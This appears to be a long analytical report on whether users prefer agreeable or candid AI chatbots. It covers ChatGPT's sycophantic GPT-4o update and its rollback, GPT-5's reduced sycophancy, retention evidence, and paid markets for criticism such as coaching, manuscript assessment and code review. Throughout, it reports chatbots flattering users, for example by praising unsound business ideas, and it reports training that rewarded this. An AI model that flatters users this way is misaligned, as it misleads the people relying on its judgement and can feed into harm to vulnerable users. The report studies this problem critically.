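None of these experiments compared three such versions directly, but the evidence favours the warm and complete one. Like the blunt version, it keeps her attention on the price rather than on herself, which Kluger and DeNisi linked to better results. The buried version draws her attention to her passion and thoughtfulness, which don't help her fix anything. The warm and complete version also tells her what she could do next, much as the call-centre emails did, and its praise may help a beginner stay motivated.

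*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a study of academics who received AI comments on their peer reviews, notes that people often respond better to supportive or optional wording than to direct correction. For a founder who is selling at a loss, optional wording suits the remedy, because the founder can choose between raising the price and cutting delivery costs. It doesn't suit the loss itself, because "You may want to keep an eye on margins" makes a certain loss sound like a minor risk.

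She might well give the version that buries the criticism a good rating, at least until she sees the first month's accounts. The blunt version could still be the best choice if she tends to skim, because it doesn't open with a compliment where she might stop reading.

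## Do people leave an AI that agrees with them less?

A founder who enjoys a flattering review of her meal-box plan may think less of the review after seeing her first month's accounts. She might then abandon the chatbot, or return to it for comfort. Ratings collected right after a conversation can't show which, but retention data can, and chatbot companies track it closely. Most of the public data comes from OpenAI, which made ChatGPT more agreeable in the spring of 2025 and less agreeable that August, while also making other changes both times.

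### The update that brought users back

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company. OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many versions and ran A/B tests on some users with the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

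The claim about daily returns comes from four employees the article does not name. In its own account, OpenAI confirms only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Neither account gives the size of the difference.

OpenAI also had staff talk to each new model before release, in what it called a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three unnamed employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. It says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The company had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and it trusted the users who had tried the model over the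 testers' doubts.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Vocal users immediately complained that ChatGPT was giving them a lot of unearned praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to restrain the model, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

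Users may have returned to HH for reasons other than flattery, because it differed from its predecessor in several ways. OpenAI had also tried to improve how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and to give it fresher data. A chatbot that remembers someone's projects gives them a reason to return whether or not it flatters them. HH was also the best performer among several candidates, so luck probably explains part of its lead.

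The complaints are no better as evidence that flattery drives people away. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, before anyone could have measured long-term retention, and neither account reports a fall in use. The people who complained may also have been too few to affect the averages in the A/B test much. Some of them probably saw the flattery in other people's screenshots, where it is easier to recognise than in a conversation about one's own plans.

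OpenAI suggested another explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If people enjoy praise at first and then tire of it, a flattering model would do well in a short test but lose users later. That is plausible, but OpenAI published no data showing that users had tired of HH.

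When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic by its own account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept that version because it was better than earlier ones at mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT kept growing that summer, so the model's flattery did not cause users to leave en masse.

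### Training on millions of choices

HH's flattery had a longer history. People involved in training GPT-4o have described a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization", in which ChatGPT reportedly asked users millions of times a day which of two responses they preferred, and the company trained the model on a distillation of their answers. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these preferences did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o was popular, so engineers kept using the preferences in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

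If this account is right, users were rewarding something other than ability. That may have been agreement, but it may also have been a warmer tone, clearer formatting or longer answers. The method recorded only which response people liked when they read it, not whether they later regretted the choice.

### A less agreeable successor

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to be less sycophantic by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that answers most questions. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

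Those tests compared the two models in ordinary use, so they came close to showing whether people leave a less agreeable AI. But OpenAI published the fall in sycophancy without saying whether people who got GPT-5 came back as often.

The public reaction was fierce. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls it the largest user backlash in the company's history. Part of it concerned the model's personality, and some users compared the change to losing a close friend. However, OpenAI had changed much more than how often ChatGPT agreed with people:

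- **Access.** Older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, without any transition period, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison (2025)).
- **Limits and length.** MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) describes users who reached their usage limits too quickly or found the replies too short.
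- **Ability.** Some users thought that GPT-5 could not do tasks that GPT-4o had managed. The system that chose which model should answer each question also failed for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Altman put it in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

Someone who threatened to cancel that week might have missed the compliments, but might equally have run out of messages. OpenAI responded to several complaints at once by promising paying users double the limits and letting them go back to GPT-4o, according to the announcement that Willison reproduced.

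Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company's examples, "Good question" and "Great start", and its statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI apparently believed it could restore the warmth users had missed without restoring the agreement. But "Great start" is still praise, and a plan that loses $5 on every box wouldn't deserve it.

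### Did fewer people use it?

Days after GPT-5 launched, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that usage had risen since its release (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Altman told reporters that revenue from the service that lets developers build on OpenAI's models had roughly doubled within 48 hours. That revenue has little to do with whether people accept criticism, and a famous product's launch attracts curious visitors however agreeable the product is.

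In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He also wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four unnamed employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

This is the best public hint that a less agreeable model hurt OpenAI, because Turley could see the usage data. But "not connecting" could refer to a cold tone, and rivals' products were improving at the same time. A growth target also doesn't imply that people were leaving.

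ChatGPT's total user numbers don't show whether people leave an AI less when it agrees with them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew HH, 700 million shortly after GPT-5 came out, and 900 million by March 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Turley. That is a gain of roughly 57 million users a month before GPT-5 and 29 million a month afterwards. Growth may have slowed because people liked GPT-5 less, or because competitors had improved and fewer people had yet to try ChatGPT. Totals also combine new and returning users, so they can rise while many people leave.

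### The few who stayed with GPT-4o

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On its face, this suggests that very few users wanted the more agreeable model enough to select it.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. After August, OpenAI offered it only to paying customers, but the 0.1% appears to be a share of all users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Paying customers also had to pick it from a menu, and Turley said the vast majority of users never leave the default model. Someone who used GPT-4o for personal matters once a week would also be missing from the count on most days.

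The alternatives to GPT-4o had also changed by then. OpenAI said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some people may have switched because the newer models offered what they had missed about GPT-4o. Others may have stayed with GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to agreement, since OpenAI had brought it back partly for customers who needed time to move their creative work.

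Even 0.1% of daily users is about 100,000 people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, which assumes 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of daily users, which would at least double that number. Some of those who objected to GPT-4o's retirement tried to recreate it on their own computers, and thousands of messages about it arrived while Altman was a guest on a live podcast. One admirer wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Their strong preference seems to have been for companionship, which is different from wanting an AI to approve a bad business plan.

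### A blind comparison of the two models

Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and human evaluations, ran a blind test at its own expense to compare the models without the influence of anger over the launch. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both answered in each conversation, and neither the evaluators nor the staff running the test knew which was which. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie.

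Surge AI describes this in one place as a slight preference for GPT-4o and in another as a clear one. It may be neither. If the conversations were independent, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√[(0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²) ÷ 850] ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 11 points in favour of GPT-4o to 1 point in favour of GPT-5. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because there were more conversations than evaluators, and two verdicts from one person are likely to resemble each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap, Surge AI would have needed about 2,850 independent conversations. In another blind test, which users took online and whose results some of them posted on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5, as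 VentureBeat reported. People chose whether to take that test and whether to share their result, so it is weaker evidence still.

The evaluators marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in only 9% of conversations, and GPT-5 in 2%. When they preferred GPT-4o, they often praised its natural phrasing or its grasp of their feelings. Some disliked GPT-5 because it offered bullet-pointed solutions when they wanted to vent, while others liked it because it asked follow-up questions.

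In one conversation, an evaluator complained of having no success at dating. GPT-4o called them "worthy of love, just as you are". GPT-5 also validated them, but suggested working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator wanted practical advice and judged GPT-5 much better, because GPT-4o had offered nothing constructive. Another evaluator felt that GPT-5 met their need for logic but missed their vulnerability, which GPT-4o had noticed.

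### Three weeks with one chatbot

In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to an affirming, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot at all. The chatbots were meant to differ only in how they responded to people's views. Participants with a chatbot were to hold 12 conversations with it, four a week, each with at least seven exchanges. They chose from topics that would often invite candid criticism, in which they had done, or were considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

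Of the participants with a chatbot, 84.3% completed all 12 conversations. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbot styles, so there was no sign that people were more likely to quit with the challenging chatbot.

But participants had good reasons to stay. They earned a median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus if they finished all 12 conversations. They also had a schedule for when to come back. Ordinary users have to remember to return on their own, and they can open a rival company's chatbot instead.

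The experiment was also too small to rule out a difference that would alarm most companies. With about 350 people in each group and a dropout rate of 15.7%, it would probably have missed a true difference of five percentage points between two styles, or five extra customers lost per hundred within three weeks.

Other results suggest that people would have been less likely to leave the affirming chatbot than the neutral one if they had been free to leave. Participants felt more understood by the affirming chatbot from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one. They also became more inclined to seek personal advice from it. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their inclination to ask the AI and their inclination to ask friends or family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. These results count against the idea that people quickly tire of agreement.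 However, three weeks may be too short for people to regret a decision the chatbot affirmed, such as ending a friendship.

### What a proper test would need

Companies still publish figures on how sycophantic their models are. Anthropic's 2026 study, quoted by Willison, found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality, for example. But no company appears to have published how often users return to more and less candid versions of the same 2026 model.

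A company could make two versions of one model that differ only in candour. They should be equally fast, able and friendly in tone, with the same limits and memory. Training would probably work better than a system prompt, because OpenAI found that system prompts have a more limited effect. To check before the test that the candid version isn't merely contrarian, researchers could give both versions a mix of sound plans and plans with known faults. The candid version should find more of the serious faults without raising more false alarms.

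The company would then randomly assign each user to one version and keep them on it. If users got different versions in different conversations, nobody could tell which version had led them to stay. One group could keep the current model while the other got a more candid one, so that nobody received extra flattery for the research.

The number of users matters a great deal. Suppose half of all users normally come back in a given month, and candour would raise or lower that share by one percentage point. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group would need about

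2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.8² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,200 people

where 2.8 is the multiplier that those two probabilities require. That is roughly 40,000 per group, far more than in any of the academic experiments on agreeable chatbots described so far. If the effect were half as large, each group would need about 157,000. For ChatGPT, this is easy. Two groups of 40,000 would be fewer than one in 10,000 of its weekly users, and a change of one point across 900 million users would amount to nine million people.

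The test should run for months, because the benefit of candour often takes time to appear. In the first week the founder can only compare how two replies feel, but by the third month she will know whether her business makes money. People used to an ordinary chatbot may also find a more candid one jarring until they adjust, which would distort the results of a short test. Including people who have just signed up would help to separate this reaction to novelty from the effect of candour, because they have less to get used to.

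A measure of whether people leave should include renewals as well as visits, since a subscriber who gets what they need the first time may visit less often but still renew. Small differences in the renewal rate also add up. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, 28% remain after a year, compared with 32% if 91% renew.

The company should also report results by subject, because an average could hide opposite effects. Suppose 60% of users mainly bring their work to the chatbot and the other 40% bring personal problems. If candour raised the return rate by two points in the first group and lowered it by three in the second, the overall rate would not change. The company might conclude that users were indifferent to candour, when both groups cared about it.

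### How a company's income affects its incentives

OpenAI says its interests match its users'. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, and argues that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes they will "subscribe for the long haul". The chatbot that does best on one of these measures may not do best on another.

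Suppose the founder consults a cheering chatbot 30 times a month. When her business fails after two months, she might leave, or she might not blame the chatbot and stay all year. Now suppose a candid chatbot tells her about the $5 loss, and she then consults it six times a month for a year. The table compares what a company would earn in each case, using invented figures of 5 cents in advertising revenue per visit or $20 a month for a subscription.

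| | Cheering, she leaves | Cheering, she stays | Candid, she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the first month | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Visits in the year | 60 | 360 | 72 |
| Advertising income in the year | $3.00 | $18.00 | $3.60 |
| Subscription income in the year | $40 | $240 | $240 |

A company funded by advertising would see five times as many visits to the cheering chatbot after a month, and might end the test there. Over the year, candour would earn the company slightly more if flattery eventually drove the customer away, but far less if she stayed. A company that sells subscriptions gains little from the extra visits, which add to its computing costs, and loses a lot if she cancels. Its incentive to be candid still depends on her connecting the failed business with the advice, which she may not do if she never recognised the flattery.

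OpenAI has mixed incentives. It sells subscriptions, but the October memo set a target for daily users, which gives it a reason to encourage frequent visits. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that in 2026 OpenAI was building advertising products inside ChatGPT while investing in coding tools for businesses.

Frequent visits can also be a sign that something is wrong. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died. Some people came back every day for hours at a time. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company would be wrong to treat their visits as a sign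 of satisfaction.

When an employer pays for a chatbot, the person who hears the criticism is no longer the customer. If the founder's old boss bought one for his restaurant managers, he would want it to catch a dish priced below cost, because he would bear the loss. The manager who set the price might prefer not to hear about it. Business customers should therefore want candour more than individuals do, although an employer may also cancel a tool that staff dislike and stop using. Businesses also want stability. OpenAI let its business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after it retired the model for everyone else, according to OpenAI's help pages.

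## Who pays for criticism, and what are they buying?

Many companies already arrange for people to criticize their employees' work, much as a restaurant owner might buy a critical chatbot for his managers. Employers hire coaches for their managers, and software companies have programmers check one another's code. Some people also buy criticism for themselves, such as novelists who pay an editor to assess a draft. These practices take money or working time, so they are better evidence of demand than survey answers. But sellers usually combine criticism with other services, which customers may care about more.

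### What coaching clients get

Coaching looks like a large market for criticism. The International Coaching Federation's *Coaching Industry Continues Global Growth with $5.34 Billion USD Revenue* (2025) estimates that the world's 122,974 coaches earn $5.34 billion a year, or about $43,000 each. The federation, a professional body that accredits coaches, based the estimate on a survey of more than 10,000 people in 127 countries. Its *Coaching as a Strategic Advantage* reports that revenue has grown 17% since 2023 and that employers sponsor nearly six in ten clients.

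The other clients presumably pay for their own coaching, which can be expensive. *Qualitative evaluation of a coaching and leadership program for early-stage researchers* gives 2025 prices of $200 to $500 an hour for highly experienced or certified coaches, and $50 to $150 for others.

None of these figures shows how much criticism clients receive, and many coaches don't regard finding fault as their job. De Haan and Nilsson write in *What Can We Know about the Effectiveness of Coaching* that coaching involves shared inquiry, reflection, support and challenge. Only the challenge resembles criticism, and a coach can challenge someone just by asking a question. For example, a coach might ask a manager who talks over his staff, "What do people do in your meetings after you speak?" and leave him to work out the fault himself.

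*The Realities of Executive Coaching* (Coutu and Kauffman, 2009) provides the most detailed evidence on what coaches do, though it is old. In it, 140 executive coaches ranked the four most common reasons for hiring them, with four points for first place down to one for fourth. Developing promising managers and helping executives move into new roles together earned 48% of the points, and acting as a sounding board earned 26%. Dealing with "derailing" behaviour, meaning conduct that could wreck an executive's career, earned only 12%, though 87% of the coaches had done it at some time. This suggests that most executive coaches occasionally provide criticism but are seldom hired mainly for it.

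Coaches also collect criticism from other people. In the same survey, 77% named 360-degree feedback among their most valuable tools. In this procedure, an executive's boss, colleagues and subordinates rate the executive, and the coach helps interpret the results.

These ratings may not make coaching more effective. In *The Effectiveness of Workplace Coaching* (2016), Rebecca Jones, Stephen Woods and Yves Guillaume pooled 17 studies and found an average benefit of 0.36 standard deviations, enough to lift an average employee above about 64% of those without a coach. The benefit was smaller when coaching included ratings from several sources. One possible explanation, based on Kluger and DeNisi's theory, is that scores from colleagues make a manager think about his standing instead of his work. Another is that employers order ratings mainly for managers who are already struggling, but 17 studies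 are too few to settle the matter.

*Workplace coaching*, a 2023 meta-analysis, found that coaches who worked inside an organisation were more effective than outsiders. Insiders can see how a manager behaves, so their comments may be more specific. They may also have more influence over what happens next.

De Haan and Nilsson's newer analysis pooled 37 randomised trials with 2,528 participants and estimated a larger average benefit, of 0.59 standard deviations. They also found signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The effects were larger when clients reported their own progress than when someone else measured it. A client who likes his coach may rate his improvement higher than his staff would, much as users may overrate advice from an agreeable chatbot.

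In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (2026), de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack offered free coaching to 114 leaders, most of them at one multinational education company. They randomly assigned the leaders to four weekly one-hour sessions with a human coach, a chatbot they were to consult for an hour a week, or a waiting list. Those with a human coach reported more success with their goals and more confidence in their abilities than those on the waiting list. Those with the chatbot did no better than the waiting list group on most measures.

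People in the chatbot group spent an average of about 86 minutes in total with the chatbot, instead of the suggested four hours, but adjusting for this made little difference to the results. Four people left the group and asked for a human coach. Clients may value a person's attention, or work harder when they know someone will ask about their progress. The trial doesn't show how leaders would respond to an AI critic, because the chatbot followed a script about setting goals and mostly asked questions. The trial also ran in May 2024, and models have improved greatly since.

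Participants in the trial could choose whether their line manager would see their coaching goals and rate their progress, and only 81 of the 114 agreed. A goal such as "stop avoiding difficult conversations" is an admission of weakness, so some of the others may have wanted to keep it from the person who decides their promotion. Nearly 70% of coaches in Coutu and Kauffman's survey kept the executive's manager informed of progress, usually with the executive's agreement, so a client whose employer pays for criticism may have to let others see it.

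Executives say they would welcome more advice than they get. *Research: What CEOs Really Want from Coaching* (Gavett, 2013) describes a survey of 200 chief executives, board directors and other senior executives. Two-thirds of the chief executives received no outside advice on their leadership, yet almost all said they would be receptive to a coach's suggestions. Chief executives can usually afford a coach, so money probably wasn't the obstacle. Some may have been too busy to look for one, but it is also easy to tell a surveyor that one is open to suggestions. The consultancy that helped run the survey advises chief executives, so it had an interest in finding unmet demand.

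Coaching revenue is a poor measure of demand for criticism, because someone could spend $5,000 on a coach and receive encouragement, a place to think aloud and a weekly deadline without ever hearing what they do badly.

### What novelists pay for

Manuscript assessment comes much closer to selling criticism alone. An editor reads an unpublished book and writes a report on its structure, characters, style and chances in the market, but leaves all the correction and revision to the writer.

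Editors in the United States typically charge 1.5 to 1.8 cents a word for this, according to the Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,100 members. The table applies its fiction rates to an 80,000-word novel.

| Service | What the writer gets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reading | An early reader's reactions | $400–$640 |
| Manuscript assessment | A report on strengths and faults | $1,200–$1,440 |
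| Proofreading | Corrected spelling and punctuation | $960–$1,600 |
| Developmental editing | Detailed work on structure and content | $2,400–$2,800 |

A critique of a novel therefore costs about as much as having its punctuation corrected. The median assessment costs only $600, presumably because many customers send shorter manuscripts or pay less than the usual rate. British prices are similar. Writers & Artists' *Editing services price list* lists a review of an 80,000 to 89,999-word manuscript at £930. It also lists a £120 service called "How Strong Is Your Book Idea?" and a £199 "Beat the Rejection Consultation".

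These purchases are unusually good evidence of demand because the writer pays with her own money, by choice, and need not show the report to anyone. If she pays £930, she must expect the report's practical value, plus any pleasure it might bring, to outweigh the hurt to her ego by at least £930. She usually buys the assessment before approaching agents or self-publishing, so she can still use what she learns.

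Someone who pays for criticism may be hoping for praise. A writer who has spent four years on a novel might pay £930 expecting to hear that it is ready. Jericho Writers' *Manuscript assessment from outstanding editors*, a British company's sales page, lists prices starting at £415. Customers get a report of about 3,500 words with steps for fixing each problem, and they can put questions to the editor afterwards. The company also refers strong manuscripts to literary agents, so a writer could be paying mainly for a chance at an agent.

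The testimonials on the page suggest that the company expects writers to want criticism from someone who also believes in their book. One customer thanks an editor for a "tough-love analysis" of a memoir that a large publisher later bought. Another, who was shortlisted for the Women's Prize for Fiction in 2025, calls her editor "honest and forthright" and is glad she took a few more months to improve her novel. Others are grateful for encouragement, including one whose editor "restored my faith in my writing". This mix of criticism and encouragement resembles the warm and complete version of the advice about the $5 loss. The company chose these comments, so they can't show how most customers felt.

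Repeat customers are better evidence that people want the criticism itself, because they already know what an assessment is like. Jericho Writers offers a 10% discount on a second read and quotes two customers who had bought more than one assessment. It does not publish how many customers come back.

### Why programmers put up with code review

Programmers receive criticism far more often than novelists do, and most have no choice about it. In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a shared program, and at least one colleague reads it, comments on it and approves it before it takes effect.

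Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers and managers named finding defects as the main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned defects. The largest group, 29%, suggested improvements such as making the code more readable or consistent, so programmers often hear criticism of code that already works. Many other comments were questions from reviewers trying to understand the change.

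Google requires review for nearly all code changes. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues studied its system in *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (2018), using interviews, a survey and records of nine million changes. An early employee had introduced review to make programmers write code that others could understand. The typical change altered about 24 lines, and review typically took less than four hours. Hearing about a fault in 24 lines is a small matter, since it reveals much less about a programmer's talent than a 3,500-word report on a first novel reveals about a novelist's.

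Code review can still upset developers. For *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings About Code Review* (2020), Carolyn Egelman and colleagues surveyed 1,317 developers at Google about "pushback", which they defined as the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. They found that pushback was relatively rare but harmful when it occurred. If a programmer submits three changes a week and one review in 100 turns unpleasant, they will have one or two bad experiences a year, and they may remember those better than the other reviews, which went smoothly.

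The most obvious reason code review survives is that companies require it. Because every programmer has to submit code, no one looks unsure of themselves by asking for a review. Reviewers also have a reason not to humiliate a colleague, since they may soon need that colleague's approval for their own code.

The criticism is also easier to take because it is about the code. Anyone can check a comment like "This fails if the list is empty" by running the program with an empty list. The programmer doesn't have to trust the reviewer's judgement, and has little to gain from arguing if the program crashes. Comments about style are harder to prove, but many companies have written style rules that settle them.

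Criticism is also more useful when it comes early enough to prevent a loss, since afterward it mainly serves to assign blame. A programmer who learns about a fault before the change takes effect may lose ten minutes. Dealing with the same fault after customers have lost data could take days and require a public apology.

Code review therefore shows that people can live with frequent criticism when an organisation arranges it well, but not that they would choose it. If Google made review optional, some programmers might skip it when they were busy, even if they were generally glad of it.

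### AI critics for code

Companies now sell AI systems that review code by posting comments on a proposed change. In 2025, CodeRabbit, one of the larger sellers, listed its main plan at $24 per programmer per month with annual billing. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, charged $40 a month for its reviewer, Bugbot. These are small sums for an employer. If an hour of a programmer's time costs $60, a $24 plan pays for itself by saving 24 minutes a month.

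Many companies pay for AI code review, according to the vendors' own figures. CodeRabbit said in September 2025 that it had more than 8,000 business customers. Cursor reported in January 2026 that, before merging their code, programmers fixed more than 70% of the bugs its review tool Bugbot pointed out, up from 52% the previous summer. Cursor used an AI model to judge whether each bug had been fixed, and it had an obvious interest in a high number.

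Results from field studies are less favorable. In *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2025), Umut Cihan and colleagues studied an AI reviewer at Beko, a maker of household appliances. Programmers there marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, but the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend varied between projects. Most of the programmers thought the tool had improved the code slightly. They also complained of faulty reviews, unnecessary corrections and irrelevant comments.

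*BitsAI-CR* (2025), by Tao Sun and colleagues, describes a reviewer that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built for its own staff. Programmers later changed 26.7% of the lines it had flagged in one programming language. This figure is much lower than 73.8% partly because the two measure different things. A programmer can mark a comment as resolved after deciding that it needs no action, whereas ByteDance counted only lines that had changed. Even a changed line doesn't prove that the criticism was good, since the programmer might have rewritten it anyway.

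Complaints about false alarms make sense even when a tool is useful on average. A comment is worth reading if

share of comments that are right × time a right comment saves > time needed to check a comment

If a programmer takes five minutes to check a comment and a correct one saves an hour, an AI reviewer is worth using when more than one comment in 12 is right. But a programmer who has checked six false alarms in a row may stop reading, and will then miss the correct comment too. An AI critic therefore has to be right much more often than one time in 12. Sellers can also keep customers by making comments quicker to check. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), Kexin Sun and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 AI comments on public software projects and found that programmers were more likely to act on concise comments that included a piece of code.

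Adam Alami and Neil Ernst interviewed 20 software engineers for *Human and Machine* (2025). The engineers had less need to manage their emotions when an AI reviewed their code, but sometimes found its feedback harder work because it was too detailed. In terms of the earlier formula, the AI's criticism was easier on the ego but took more time, which is a good trade for people who dread review but a poor one for those who never minded it.

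These studies describe tools from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so false alarms may be less of a problem now. The engineers' complaint about excessive detail may still apply, because a comment can be accurate and still not be worth reading.

### AI critics for research papers

Researchers can also have an AI check a paper before they publish it. Conlon and Schwardmann, economists who study whether people want agreement from AI, state in their paper on sycophancy that they used one such service, Refine, to check it for consistency and clarity. This is only an anecdote, but their situation made criticism easy to want. They could check each comment against the paper and fix any mistakes in private before readers found them.

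In a larger test, Google offered authors free, private feedback from an AI model on their papers before the submission deadline for the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading computer science conference. Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff of Google report in *Gemini provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists at STOC 2026* (2025) that authors chose to use it for more than 80% of submitted papers. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, 97% found the feedback helpful and 97% said they would use the tool again.

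These are the company's own figures, and people who disliked the tool may have ignored the survey. The 80% is harder to dismiss because it records a choice. Most authors knowingly asked for a list of possible errors in work that might have taken them a year. They also knew that human reviewers would soon look for the same errors, so without the tool they would probably have heard the criticism later, when it could lead to rejection. The experiment doesn't show how many would have paid, but it suggests that the prospect of hurt pride kept few of these authors from accepting criticism when it was free.

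### Conditions under which criticism sells

The markets differ in several ways that could affect demand.

| | Who pays | Can the recipient verify the fault? | Can they still fix it? | Who else sees it? | Is it optional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Employers, for nearly six in ten clients | Sometimes | Usually | Often the client's manager | Usually |
| Manuscript assessment | The writer | Partly, since much depends on taste | Yes, before submission | Only the editor | Yes |
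| Code review by colleagues | The employer, in working time | Usually | Yes, before release | Colleagues | No |
| AI code review | Usually the employer | Usually, with some effort | Yes, before release | Usually colleagues | For the company, but often not for the programmer |
| AI paper checking | The author or a sponsor | Often | Yes, before publication | Usually nobody | Yes |

In all five cases, the recipient can usually still fix the fault. This fits the evidence from medical testing, where people were much more willing to learn about a disease if a treatment existed. It may also explain why nobody seems to have built a large business on telling people what was wrong with decisions they can no longer change.

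Being able to verify criticism seems helpful to buyers but not essential. A novelist can't prove that her second chapter is dull, but she pays for an editor's opinion because she trusts the editor's experience. So Jericho Writers' page lists the books its editors have published and the agencies they work for. An AI critic has no such career, so its customers have more reason to want criticism they can check themselves.

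Criticism that people choose to receive appears to be mostly private. Manuscript assessment and paper checking are optional, and the criticism stays private. Code review exposes a programmer's mistakes to colleagues, but the employer requires it. Coaching is a partial exception because it is usually optional and the client's manager often hears about it, but most coaching contains little criticism. People may therefore be willing to buy criticism in private, and to accept it in front of others if everybody has to, while few volunteer for it in public.

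That pattern rests on only five cases and has exceptions. For example, adults pay for group dance lessons in which a teacher corrects them in front of strangers. But everyone in the class makes mistakes and gets corrected, so the lessons resemble code review once a person has enrolled.

Some people also seek criticism in public because it makes them look good. *Why do Some Respond and Develop more from Coaching than Others* (MacGabhann, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on "coachability", which it defines as the willingness and ability to seek, receive and act on constructive feedback. It cites studies that link coachability to performance and to investors' decisions. A founder who asks investors what is wrong with her business might want their opinion, but she might also want to show them she can take advice. She doesn't have that second motive when she asks a chatbot in private.

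### What the pattern suggests about chatbots

Criticism from a general chatbot is usually private and optional, but whether the user can verify and fix a fault depends on what they ask it to criticize.

This suggests that people are most likely to welcome candid criticism when they show a chatbot unfinished work with faults they can check, such as a spreadsheet, a program or a job application they haven't sent yet. They are likely to want it less for a finished poem or a past quarrel. In the experiments on agreeable chatbots, people favoured approval for quarrels but not for technical problems, which is broadly consistent with this.

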